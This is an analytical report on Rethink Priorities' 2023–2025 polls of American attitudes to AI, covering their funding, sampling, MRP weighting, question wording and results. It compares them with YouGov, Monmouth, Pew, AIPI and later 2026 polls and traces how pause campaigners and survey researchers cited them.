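# How Rethink Priorities' AI polling was used and received in policy debates

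## Rethink Priorities' AI polls and how they were made

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a US think tank that has polled American adults about artificial intelligence since April 2023. Its survey team, which David Moss leads with Jamie Elsey, has asked people whether AI research should pause, whether a federal agency should regulate AI, how much they worry about AI and how likely they think it is to cause human extinction. How reliable the results are depends on who ran the polls, whom they reached and how the analysts handled the responses.

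### The organisation and its money

Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities (RP) in January 2018. In *Rethink Priorities plans for 2019*, they described its purpose as research to help effective altruism (EA) spend its time and money better. Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charities who use evidence to look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and many of its members count advanced AI among the main threats to humanity's future. RP runs the movement's own community survey and has written dozens of reports for the movement's large funders. In a late 2023 appeal to donors, RP said it wanted to remain an organisation that is "intellectually independent and serves the EA community" (Rethink Priorities, 2023).

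According to the same appeal, RP had run three AI surveys by then, all of which lacked institutional support and relied on individual donors. These are presumably the three studies that Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) announced to the press that September. Open Philanthropy, a bigger funder close to effective altruism, backed the later tracking survey, Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities general support 2024* describes a further $2.1 million grant, which covers surveys and several other programmes.

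RP calls itself non-partisan, meaning that it takes no money from candidates or party committees and does not poll for them. It can still have a stake in the subject. RP built up an AI governance team that became a separate think tank, and in 2023 it put 23% of its resources into AI, compared with 9% into surveys and data analysis on all topics. In its 2023 appeal, RP also sought $40,000 for work on AI risk outreach, including experiments on what makes the case for AI risk more persuasive. This doesn't show that the polls are biased, and RP published results that are awkward for campaigners, such as how little most people worry about AI from day to day. But it is a reason to examine how the polls were designed rather than rely on the non-partisan label.

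### Two public appeals and five surveys

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The polling company YouGov soon asked Americans about the letter. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) checked YouGov's results using somewhat different wording. They estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause and 70% a federal regulator.

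The second appeal came in May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another non-profit. Its statement is a single sentence. It holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war", and prominent figures in AI companies and AI research signed it. RP had a poll in the field by 2 June. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, put agreement at 59%. (Jamie E is Elsey's name on the Effective Altruism Forum, where RP posts much of its work.)

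| Survey | Fieldwork | Answers analysed | Panel | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 poll | 14 or 21 April 2023 | 2,444 | Prolific | Pause, regulation, worry, extinction, good versus harm |
| June 2023 poll | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 | Prolific | CAIS statement, worry, chance of extinction by 2100 |
| Disagreement study | Published August 2023 | 342, from 1,101 recruits | Prolific | Why people reject the CAIS statement |
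| Pulse, wave 1 | July–September 2024 | 4,890 | CloudResearch | Giving, charitable causes, AI |
| Pulse, wave 2 | February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | Not stated in the AI report | Giving, charitable causes, AI |

The April date is uncertain because Rethink Priorities' own texts are inconsistent. The version on its website gives 14 April throughout, while the version it posted on the forum gives 14 April in the summary and 21 April in the methods. The one-week difference doesn't affect anything below.

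Jamie E and Moss also mention that the June poll contained three more questions about AI, which RP kept for private analysis. Pollsters commonly do this, and RP disclosed it, but the published June results cover only some of the poll's AI questions.

### Finding respondents

For the 2023 surveys, RP recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Because this is an opt-in panel, nobody knows the chance that any given American would end up in the sample, unlike in a poll that draws addresses at random. RP set no quotas for age, sex or anything else. Members saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes" before they entered, so people keen on AI had no special reason to click. The April questionnaire took about five minutes and paid £0.75, roughly 93 cents.

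The polls included two attention checks among the demographic questions, one at the start and one near the end. The analysis excluded anyone who failed either one. Of 2,523 people sampled in April, 2,444 gave consent, finished and passed, as did 2,407 of 2,503 in June. These low losses suggest that Prolific's members read the questions. But people can read a question without having a view on it, and Elsey and Moss worried that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" made up on the spot.

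Pulse needed far heavier filtering. RP recruited wave 1 through CloudResearch, a company that draws on several online panels, and this time set quotas to match the census. Of 8,034 people who started, 4,890 remained at the end. Some quit or failed the first checks. Software flagged others as likely bots, duplicates or frauds, and a final screen removed people who repeatedly missed items that nearly everyone should pick or repeatedly chose fake ones. Even after this filtering, RP estimated that 8% of adults would claim to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term its staff had invented, so single-digit percentages from online polls may partly reflect false answers.

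### Turning a lopsided sample into a national estimate

People who join Prolific are not representative of the US population. RP corrects for this with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which has three steps.

The analysts begin with a regression, a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from their characteristics. RP's model uses age, sex, race, education, household income, party, region and state, plus the state's Republican vote share in 2020. These combine into many thousands of types of person, far more than there are respondents, so most types have nobody in the sample. The model is "multilevel", which means that it estimates the answers of a group with few respondents partly from those respondents and partly from the answers of similar people.

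The analysts next count how many Americans belong to each type, mostly using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. For party, Elsey and Moss used a second model built on the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. Finally, the first model predicts each type's answer, and the analysts multiply each prediction by that type's share of the population and add up the results.

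An invented example with only two groups shows the arithmetic. Suppose half of all adults are younger and half are older, but 80% of the sample is younger. Suppose also that 45% of the younger people and 60% of the older people support some policy. The raw figure is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60, or 48%. Counting each group as half the total, to match the population, gives 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 60, or 52.5%, which changes the result from minority to majority support.

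That improves the estimate as long as the older people on the panel think like those who never joined it. Suppose 70% of all older adults support the policy, but only 60% of those on the panel do. True support is then 57.5%, but the method still returns 52.5%. Surveying more people from the same panel would shrink the margin of error without correcting this bias. AI polls may be especially exposed to this problem, since people who take online surveys for money may well have encountered chatbots earlier than neighbours of the same age, schooling and party. Rethink Priorities warned in its Pulse report that the full uncertainty is greater than the calculated margins of error.

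In 2023 RP tested one version of this worry by asking people how often they used the internet and reweighting the sample on their answers. The estimates hardly moved. Where infrequent users differed, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so a sample of heavy users would if anything understate public concern. The polls still miss adults who never go online, about 7% of the population according to a 2021 Pew survey, but even if all of them held the same view, a result of 50% would shift by at most 3.5 points. The check provides little evidence about the other ways in which people who join survey panels differ from people who don't.

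MRP also leaves the question itself untouched. If a loaded phrase pushes every group towards yes, the weighted figure will carry the same push.

### Why some people rejected the CAIS statement

About a quarter of adults disagreed with the CAIS statement in the June poll, but the percentages didn't show why, so RP asked people for their reasons. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which Moss and Sleegers posted to the forum on 15 August 2023, reports the answers. It is the most informative part of Rethink Priorities' 2023 series because it shows what people took the statement to mean.

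RP recruited 1,101 US adults on Prolific who had not taken its earlier AI surveys. They read the statement, marked how far they agreed and briefly explained their answer in their own words. RP then analyzed the comments of only the 342 people who disagreed, about 31% of the sample. Lance Bush sorted these comments into themes, and Moss reviewed the sorting and coded the comments a second time. A comment could count under several themes, but only for what it said explicitly, so a comment that AI was nothing to worry about was not coded as denying extinction. RP did not report how often the two coders agreed, and Moss's coding may not have been independent of Bush's.

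The most common theme, found in 36% of comments, was that other priorities mattered more. Many of these respondents objected to the statement grouping AI with risks such as nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement never mentions. In 23.4% of comments, respondents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them expected other kinds of harm. In 21.6%, they said AI was not a threat yet. One respondent remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". This theme often appeared with the first, and 7.9% of comments contained both.

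The other reasons were much less common. Some 8.8% thought AI would remain under human control, often because people program it, and the same share pointed to its benefits. Five per cent thought AI incapable of doing such harm, typically because it lacks feelings or consciousness, and 2.9% attributed the fear to science fiction. Only two people objected that AI has no body.

These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed. Of everyone RP recruited, about 11% were in the "other priorities" group and about 7% explicitly denied extinction. RP did not weight this sample to match the population, so the figures describe the participants and give only a rough idea of national opinion.

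Even so, the study changes how the June result should be read. A person who thinks nuclear war is more urgent than AI can disagree with the CAIS statement and still want AI regulated, and several respondents said nearly that in their comments. Disagreement with the statement is therefore a poor measure of opposition to AI safety policy. Jamie E and Moss acknowledged in June that agreement, likewise, need not translate into support for any particular measure. There is less evidence about why people agreed, because RP never formally coded their comments. It found them less informative, since many just repeated that AI was a risk. Moss later told a reader of *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) that people's reasons for agreeing included warnings from technology experts, having seen *Terminator*, and a sense that AI was learning faster than people could handle.

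Among disagreeing respondents, 43.3% of those younger than the median age of 30 mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half, which included people in their early thirties. RP had not predicted this difference but found it while comparing groups, and advised confirming it in a larger sample. It also cautioned that people may not know their real reasons, or may come up with a reason afterward and keep their view even if someone rebuts that reason.

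Much of the write-up is about communication. RP wondered whether comparisons with nuclear war provoke a backlash, whether the word "extinction" makes claims sound less plausible, and whether correcting misconceptions would reduce opposition. These are questions a campaigner would ask, and RP presented them as hypotheses that the data could not settle.

### What Pulse found about AI

Pulse is mainly a survey about charity, covering giving habits, awareness of effective altruism and ten causes donors might support, but it also includes a block of questions on AI. In Wave 1, RP asked respondents about three positions: that AI could become a significant danger to humanity and calls for research, regulation or even a pause; that ethical problems such as biased algorithms and lost privacy deserve more attention than speculative harms; and that developers should accelerate AI to reap its benefits.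 People tended to agree with the first two and disagree with the third. RP estimated that about 73% of adults would agree more with either of the cautious positions than with acceleration.

The surprise was that the two cautious statements went together. The second plays down the kind of danger that the first describes, yet people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, with a correlation of 0.49. In wave 2 RP tried a version of the ethics statement without the dig at speculative harms. Jamie E and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, reported average agreement on a scale from −3 to +3:

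| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Ethical problems are a concern | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems matter more than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Accelerate AI | −0.3 |

They concluded that the public worries about both kinds of harm and does not take sides between the specialists who emphasize one or the other. That seems right, within limits. Some respondents may agree with whatever sounds responsible, but that can't fully explain the results, because the same people rejected acceleration. The larger problem is that the danger statement combines several remedies. Someone who wants more research but strongly opposes a pause can fully agree with it, so agreement is not evidence of support for a pause.

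In wave 1 of Pulse, AI risk ranked in the bottom half of ten causes for importance, well behind cancer research and mental health. Republicans and Democrats rated it about equally, unlike climate change, and RP saw this as an opening for bipartisan safety policy. In wave 2, though, Democrats agreed most with the cautious statements, followed by independents and then Republicans. Women and older adults were also more cautious than men and younger adults. The wave 2 report contradicts itself on race. Its summary says White adults worry more about AI, but its main text says non-White adults do.

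RP's main finding on change over time is that worry about AI has grown since 2023. RP measures this by the chance that a random adult from the later survey is more worried than one from the earlier survey, with ties counting half, so 50% means no change. The figure was 52% between April and June 2023, 56% between June 2023 and the first wave of Pulse, and 51% between the two waves of Pulse. Nearly all the growth therefore came in the interval when RP switched from Prolific without quotas to CloudResearch with quotas. That interval was also the longest, at 13 months, and a real rise over that time is quite plausible. MRP adjusts for the panels' different mixes of age, income and party, but CloudResearch's members may still have been more anxious people to begin with.

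Moss said in 2024 that RP had wanted to run Pulse every month, which would have let it track reactions to events such as new model releases, but that changes in funding had cut this to once a quarter. In practice, wave 2 started about seven months after wave 1. Jamie E and Moss expected a third wave later in 2025 to show whether worry had levelled off. A search in December 2026 found no third wave and no other AI poll by RP from 2026, so its newest published figures on AI are from spring 2025.

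## The same questions asked by YouGov, Monmouth, Pew and the AI Policy Institute

RP modelled much of its April 2023 poll on questions that YouGov and Monmouth University had already asked that year, so readers can compare the results. On some questions the figures agree to within a few points, but the share of Americans who expect AI to do more good than harm is 9% in one poll and 48% in the other.

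### A pause on AI development

On 3 April 2023, shortly after the pause letter came out, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a "six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In the question, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause, 41% of them strongly, while 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

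Critics online soon pointed out that the question mentioned a thousand supporters of a pause but no opponents. In response, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April, giving each of them one of three wordings at random. The first left out the letter, the second repeated the original question, and the third added that critics thought the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened valuable research. Support for a pause was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. (RP and others give the first figure as 58%.) YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect.

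That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because only about 333 people saw each wording and the margin of error on the gap between any two wordings is roughly seven points. The results are consistent with no wording effect or with one of ten points. They do show that the one-sided question didn't create the majority, because even the bare version had more than twice as many supporters as opponents.

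More oddly, support for a pause under the original wording fell from 69% to 61% in about a week. The second poll surveyed citizens rather than all adults, and the letter was no longer fresh news. YouGov had also moved the pause question after a series of questions about what might wipe out humanity, which would probably have raised support if it had any effect. Nobody has explained the drop, which is larger than any gap between the three wordings.

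RP asked its version about a week later, mentioning only that "some" technology leaders had signed and including the opposing view of others. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US group founded that year to argue for caution in AI policy, commissioned YouGov to ask 1,001 voters about a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), an AI Impacts list of polls updated until January 2024, includes the results, along with two later YouGov polls on the six-month pause.

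| Poll | Fieldwork in 2023 | Sample | Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 adults | Six months, citing signatories | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov test | 7–11 April | A third of 1,000 citizens | Six months, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov test | 7–11 April | A third of 1,000 citizens | Six months, citing signatories | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov test | 7–11 April | A third of 1,000 citizens | Six months, citing both sides | 60% | 20% |
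| RP | 14 or 21 April | 2,444 adults | Pause, citing both sides | 51% | 25% |
| YouGov | 1–5 June | 2,000 citizens | Six months | 56% | 20% |
| AIPI | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Legally enforced, no end date | 49% | 25% |
| YouGov | August | 1,000 citizens | Six months | 58% | 19% |

Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral framing might explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. But YouGov's third wording also gave both sides and still got 60% support. RP's counterargument may have carried more weight because it came from other technology leaders, while YouGov's came from unnamed critics, but no one has tested this.

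RP's neutral option doesn't explain most of the gap either. RP found nine points less support than YouGov did with its two-sided wording, four points more neutral or unsure responses, and five points more opposition. A neutral option can draw people from either side, but it can't turn supporters into opponents. The remaining explanation is the sample, which there is also a separate reason to suspect.

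### The CAIS statement

In the first days of June 2023, Rethink Priorities and YouGov both asked Americans about the CAIS statement. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) covered 2,000 adult citizens, of whom 55% agreed and 18% disagreed, according to AI Impacts. Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it, so the change of format made little difference.

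This comparison is cleaner than the one on the pause because both polls asked about the same statement in the same week. Among respondents who took a side, 75% agreed with the statement in YouGov's poll and 69% in RP's. On the pause, using YouGov's two-sided wording, 75% and 67% of those who took a side were in favour. RP's respondents were thus less favourable by a similar amount on both questions, although only the pause question was framed differently. The gaps of six and eight points are not far outside the margins of error, and the two organisations weight their samples differently. Still, RP's lower support for a pause seems to be due more to who answered than to how RP framed the question.

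AIPI found much higher support for the CAIS statement, with 70% agreeing and 11% disagreeing. YouGov, which had measured 55% agreement in early June, also did the fieldwork for AIPI's poll in late July. Part of the difference may come from AIPI polling voters, who tend to be older than other adults. RP had found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) mention a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% agreed.

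The rest of AIPI's questionnaire may also have affected the answers. It asked voters whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and how concerned they were about a threat to the human race. If those questions came first, they would have made people more inclined to agree. Many of the policy questions also gave brief arguments before asking for a view. AIPI is open about its purpose, writing in its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill the gap.

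That release also appears to contain a mistake. It reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, but AI Impacts' list pairs the 72% with 12%. The 8% comes from a different question, on which 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately". The error changes little, since voters favoured slowing down by a wide margin on both questions. A second AI Policy Institute release, *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*, described support for the pause more carefully, as "about half".

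### A regulator like the FDA

Several pollsters have asked whether AI should have a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale in the United States. From 26 to 30 January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults whether they favoured or opposed "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" much as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices. It found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities asked what it called a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed.

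Monmouth's design was quite different from RP's. Live interviewers called landlines and mobiles, using mostly randomly drawn numbers. They recorded "don't know" only when respondents volunteered it, which 4% did, while RP listed it as an answer and 9% chose it. This difference explains at most a few points of the gap between the two polls, and Monmouth's 5.7-point margin of error is too small to explain the rest.

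The small change in wording may have had a larger effect. RP's question began "Do you think AI should be regulated by a federal agency", put the comparison with the FDA in brackets and asked for a yes or no. Respondents could easily say yes and mean only that somebody should regulate AI. In a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022, 82% agreed with regulation in general. Monmouth asked whether people favoured or opposed having the agency, which makes the agency harder to overlook.

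Opinion may also have changed, since GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out between the two polls. The best check is from Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, which asked likely voters about a dedicated federal AI agency in March 2023 and again in September. They supported it by 62% to 27% both times. These results don't cover the weeks just after Monmouth's poll, but they give no sign that support for regulation was rising quickly.

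| Poll in 2023 | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | Agency similar to the FDA | 55% | 41% |
| Public First, March | New agency similar to the FDA | 50% | 23% |
| Data for Progress, March and September | Dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% |
| RP, April | Regulation by an agency, similarly to the FDA | 70% | 21% |
| AIPI, July | Agency regulating the use of AI | 56% | 14% |

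Supporters outnumber opponents in every row, so that finding is reliable. RP's 70% is the highest of the five figures, which makes it a poor single estimate of support. Opposition varies even more than support, from 14% to 41%. Support also differs sharply by party. In Monmouth's poll, 70% of Democrats wanted the agency, compared with 36% of Republicans.

### More good than harm?

Monmouth asked what effect it would have on society if computer scientists "really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". 9% expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good, and 46% expected about equal amounts. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% expected more good, 31% expected more harm, and 19% expected an even balance. It called this difference its largest departure from earlier polls.

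RP pointed out that its question offered several degrees of good and harm while Monmouth's offered only three answers, and that Monmouth's described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may make people imagine something hostile. It also noted that Monmouth's poll was older and smaller, but chance can't explain a 39-point difference with a sample of 805 people.

The answer options could explain why so many people chose "about equal" in Monmouth's poll. Monmouth offered only three choices, so someone who expected slightly more good than harm may have settled for the middle one, while RP let people say which way they leaned. But if the options explained the whole difference between the polls, some of the people leaving the middle should have leaned towards harm, and RP's share of pessimists was ten points lower than Monmouth's.

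AI Impacts lists a Fox News phone poll from April 2023 in which 38% of registered voters called AI good for society and 46% called it bad. Measured optimism can therefore be far higher than 9%, but pessimists still outnumbered optimists in that poll. They also led by 35% to 29% when YouGov asked in June about AI's effects on society. Of these four pollsters, only RP found more optimists than pessimists.

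RP didn't suggest this explanation, but the gap could exist because its paid survey-takers were unusually comfortable with AI. That would also fit the pause result, because RP found that people who expected more good than harm from AI were especially likely to oppose a pause. The high support for a regulator is evidence against this explanation, since optimists in RP's data were also less keen on regulation. Perhaps the easy wording of that question outweighed the panel's optimism, but that is a guess. Only an experiment that ran both questionnaires on both kinds of sample could settle it.

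Monmouth asked almost the same question about thinking computers in 2015, when 11% expected more good than harm. By 2023, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI had nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%, but the answers had hardly changed. Pew finds a similarly small share of optimists without mentioning thinking computers, though the phrase may well frighten people.

### What Pew asks

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, asks more about how people feel about AI and where it is heading than about particular proposals. Its longest-running AI question is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited, more concerned, or equally excited and concerned. America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* reports that in 2023, 52% were more concerned, 10% were more excited and 36% had mixed feelings.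 About eight months earlier, in December 2022, 38% had been more concerned.

Pew asks whether government is likely to go too far or not far enough in regulating AI, rather than describing an agency and asking people whether they approve of it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* gives the 2024 result as 58% for not far enough and 21% for too far. This is a fairer test than a yes-or-no question because both answers are complaints, so neither is the polite choice. Even with this wording, the majority for regulation is still two to one or better.

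Pew's sample is the other reason to take its figures seriously. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a standing panel of randomly selected adults, and reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 members Pew approached answered the February 2026 survey. Because nobody can sign up for the panel, it avoids the worry about RP, YouGov and AIPI that their panels consist of people who went looking for surveys. Random selection doesn't remove every bias, since many people turn down the original invitation to join.

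A 14-point jump on a panel like that is good evidence that the public became more anxious in 2023. It also makes RP's 48% less believable as a national figure, although being excited about AI is not quite the same as expecting it to do good.

### Opinion in late 2026

The newer polls agree with one another much more closely than the 2023 polls did, at least on the speed of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" in February and 2% said "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in May. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was too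 slow, and a quarter were content with the pace.

Support for AI policies depends heavily on the alternatives offered. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, this time through opt-in panels from the supplier Cint. Most of its policy questions now make people choose between two positions, each presented with its strongest objection. That is a clear improvement on 2023, although the most striking result, 86% support for a guaranteed off switch, comes from a statement people could simply agree with rather than a choice between two positions.

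One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research shows that they are safe. AIPI calls this a ban, but it is close to what others call a pause. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to it by 66% to 21%. In the earlier pause polls, people could only support or oppose a pause, so the majorities in favour may have included many voters who would have preferred strict rules. The same caveat applies to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), where 67% favoured a pause until stronger regulations were in place and 16% opposed it.

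Two other pollsters also found in September 2026 that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what AI companies should do; 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference. There were hints of this in 2023, when AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) found that most people backed a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

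Support for regulation has held up best of the 2023 findings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In AIPI's, voters preferred a formal review of advanced AI, like the one for new drugs, to a lighter approach by 68% to 20%. That nearly matches RP's 2023 result, although AIPI's 2026 question made voters weigh an alternative.

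RP's description of a public that expected more good than harm from AI has not held up, and may never have been accurate. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and found that 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. An earlier release that March, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had already described a growing number who saw more harm. Fear of the worst outcome seems to have spread too. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac now finds 73% concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", though its wording is slightly easier to agree with.

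Among Americans who gave an opinion, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs changed little, from 68% in YouGov's June 2023 poll to 65% in a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026). The share of all respondents appears to have risen from 54% to 65%, but about a fifth of YouGov's respondents picked none of the three substantive answers, while those answers add up to 100% in the CBS poll. AIPI's measure of concern fell from 62% in 2023 to 56% in June 2026, though AIPI changed its panel supplier in between.

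Partisan differences are the hardest to judge. RP found no difference between Democrats and Republicans on the pause in 2023, and AIPI described the partisan gaps in its 2026 survey as negligible. In YouGov's poll at the end of May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too fast. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the shares were 76% and 54%. Similar shares of both parties still told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority for the government. The wider gap on pace could mean that AI is becoming a partisan issue, or it could come from the change of pollster, and one autumn poll isn't enough to tell.

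## Who cited the polls, and for what

Rethink Priorities wrote in its April 2023 report that the estimates "may inform policy making and advocacy efforts". The confirmed citations come from campaigners for an AI pause, a running list of AI surveys and one large research review. Lawmakers, officials and journalists may have used the polls too, but these kinds of documents wouldn't show it. Evidence of that would be in news archives, congressional testimony, comments to federal agencies and records of the 2024 debate over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

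### What RP told the press

On 28 September 2023, Rethink Priorities announced all three of its 2023 studies in one press release. According to the headline, most Americans backed AI regulation, "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority".

RP found a majority for each half of that claim but little evidence for the link between them. The 70% who wanted a regulator came from the April poll and the 59% who agreed with the CAIS statement came from the June poll, so RP never showed that the same people held both views, let alone that one view led to the other. The share holding both could be as low as 29% of adults (70 + 59 − 100), although it is probably much higher. RP came closest to testing the link in its April report, when it checked whether people who worried about AI, or thought it might cause extinction, were more supportive of regulation. They tended to be, but RP said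 the associations "were not robust".

RP was more candid in the rest of the release than in its headline. It told reporters that 68% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, and that just 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. RP would have left those figures out if it had only wanted to alarm people.

RP's press release included none of the caution about how to read the results that RP had given in its April report. There, RP had called the results "preliminary" and warned of pseudo-opinions. It had also suggested that the public would welcome well-designed regulation, or efforts to stop companies racing each other, but that there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions. The remark about extreme positions mattered most to anyone planning a campaign, but it was uncertain too. RP based it partly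 on the finding that people expected AI to do more good than harm, the result that other pollsters contradict most sharply.

In the release, RP also understated one of the main reasons for disagreement with the CAIS statement. It reported that 7.9% of those who disagreed thought AI was not yet a threat, when the study's figure was 21.6%.

The timing can't have helped. The April results were five months old by then, and AIPI had since launched and released its own polls. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, counted about 28 good public surveys on AI in the first nine months of 2023. Several better-known pollsters had also asked the questions in RP's release.

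### Campaigners for a pause

The April figure had already been used in advocacy. In September 2023 a former RP employee who had turned to campaigning for a pause argued that the AI safety movement relied too much on technical research and quiet influence, and should take its case to the public. The campaigner cited YouGov's finding of 58–61% support for a pause, mentioned that RP had repeated the poll and got 51%, and added newer, higher figures from YouGov and AIPI. In this argument, the polls suggested that a pause was already popular, and they could put pressure on politicians or give them cover against lobbying by AI companies.

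This use of RP's work was fair in one respect, because quoting the lower number next to the higher ones gave readers a more honest picture than YouGov's figure alone.

The campaign wanted a worldwide halt to work on the most advanced models until someone could show that continuing was safe, which was much more than the polls had asked about. RP had asked about a pause on some kinds of AI research, and YouGov about one lasting six months. A person can support a six-month pause and oppose an open-ended global ban, so the 51% is weak evidence of support for the campaign's demand. RP's comment about extreme positions supported the same conclusion. Still, the campaigner's claim was that advocacy could move opinion, and RP had said explicitly that it was describing where the public stood, without ruling out that communication could shift it.

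PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt, has also used RP's polls. An older version of its *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* lists RP's pause result first under regulation, with 50% in favour and 25% against. The support figure is one percentage point too low, which makes little difference. On the current page, PauseAI still cites RP for public agreement with the CAIS statement, but no longer lists the pause result among the polls on regulation. That section now opens with a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

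The American polls on a pause that remain on PauseAI's list show more support for one. The Sentience Institute, a research group, found 69.1% support for a six-month pause, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, found that support for a government-mandated pause had risen from 56% to 66%. PauseAI may simply have been updating an old list.

In another entry on the list, PauseAI credits YouGov with finding that 72% of Americans want to slow AI down and 8% want to speed it up. PauseAI repeats the mismatched numbers from AIPI's launch release and names only the company that did the fieldwork, so readers can't tell that an advocacy group commissioned the poll.

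### Researchers who collect surveys

AI Impacts was the most thorough early user of RP's polls, and the most skeptical. Its September 2023 summary listed RP's 51% figure among five polls on a pause. It also used RP's work to suggest that surveys on AI may attract an unusually large share of answers that people don't mean. About 10% of RP's respondents said AI was already more intelligent than people, compared with 6% in a YouGov poll and 22% in one by Axios and Morning Consult.

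In the same summary, AI Impacts called AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warned that RP and two other sponsors "may have agendas too". On its full list of surveys, it added that whether RP releases a survey "may depend on its results". It gave the same warning about Data for Progress, but said only that Public First, a British polling and policy firm, might have an agenda.

Selective publication is a more serious concern than slanted wording, because readers can check the wording of a published question but can't see an unpublished poll. AI Impacts offered no evidence that RP had hidden any results. RP kept part of its June poll private, but it said so, and it published results that didn't help campaigners. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. RP could address it most simply by registering its questions publicly before fieldwork and then publishing every result.

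RP's widest academic exposure probably came in January 2025, through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from North America and Europe for policymakers, AI developers, campaigners and other researchers. Five of its six authors worked at universities. Its bibliography lists all three of RP's 2023 reports.

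In their chapter on regulation, they cited RP's finding that 70% favoured an agency like the FDA, directly after Monmouth's 55%. They described RP's figure as including people who "leaned yes" as well as firmer supporters, which is more careful than the plain "Yes" in RP's press release. They did not mention the pause result in that chapter. Elsewhere they named RP's other two reports as examples of research on extreme risks. In the same passage they warned that one survey came from an advocacy group and disclosed little about its methods, but they gave no such warning about RP. They thus treated RP as noticeably more trustworthy than AI Impacts.

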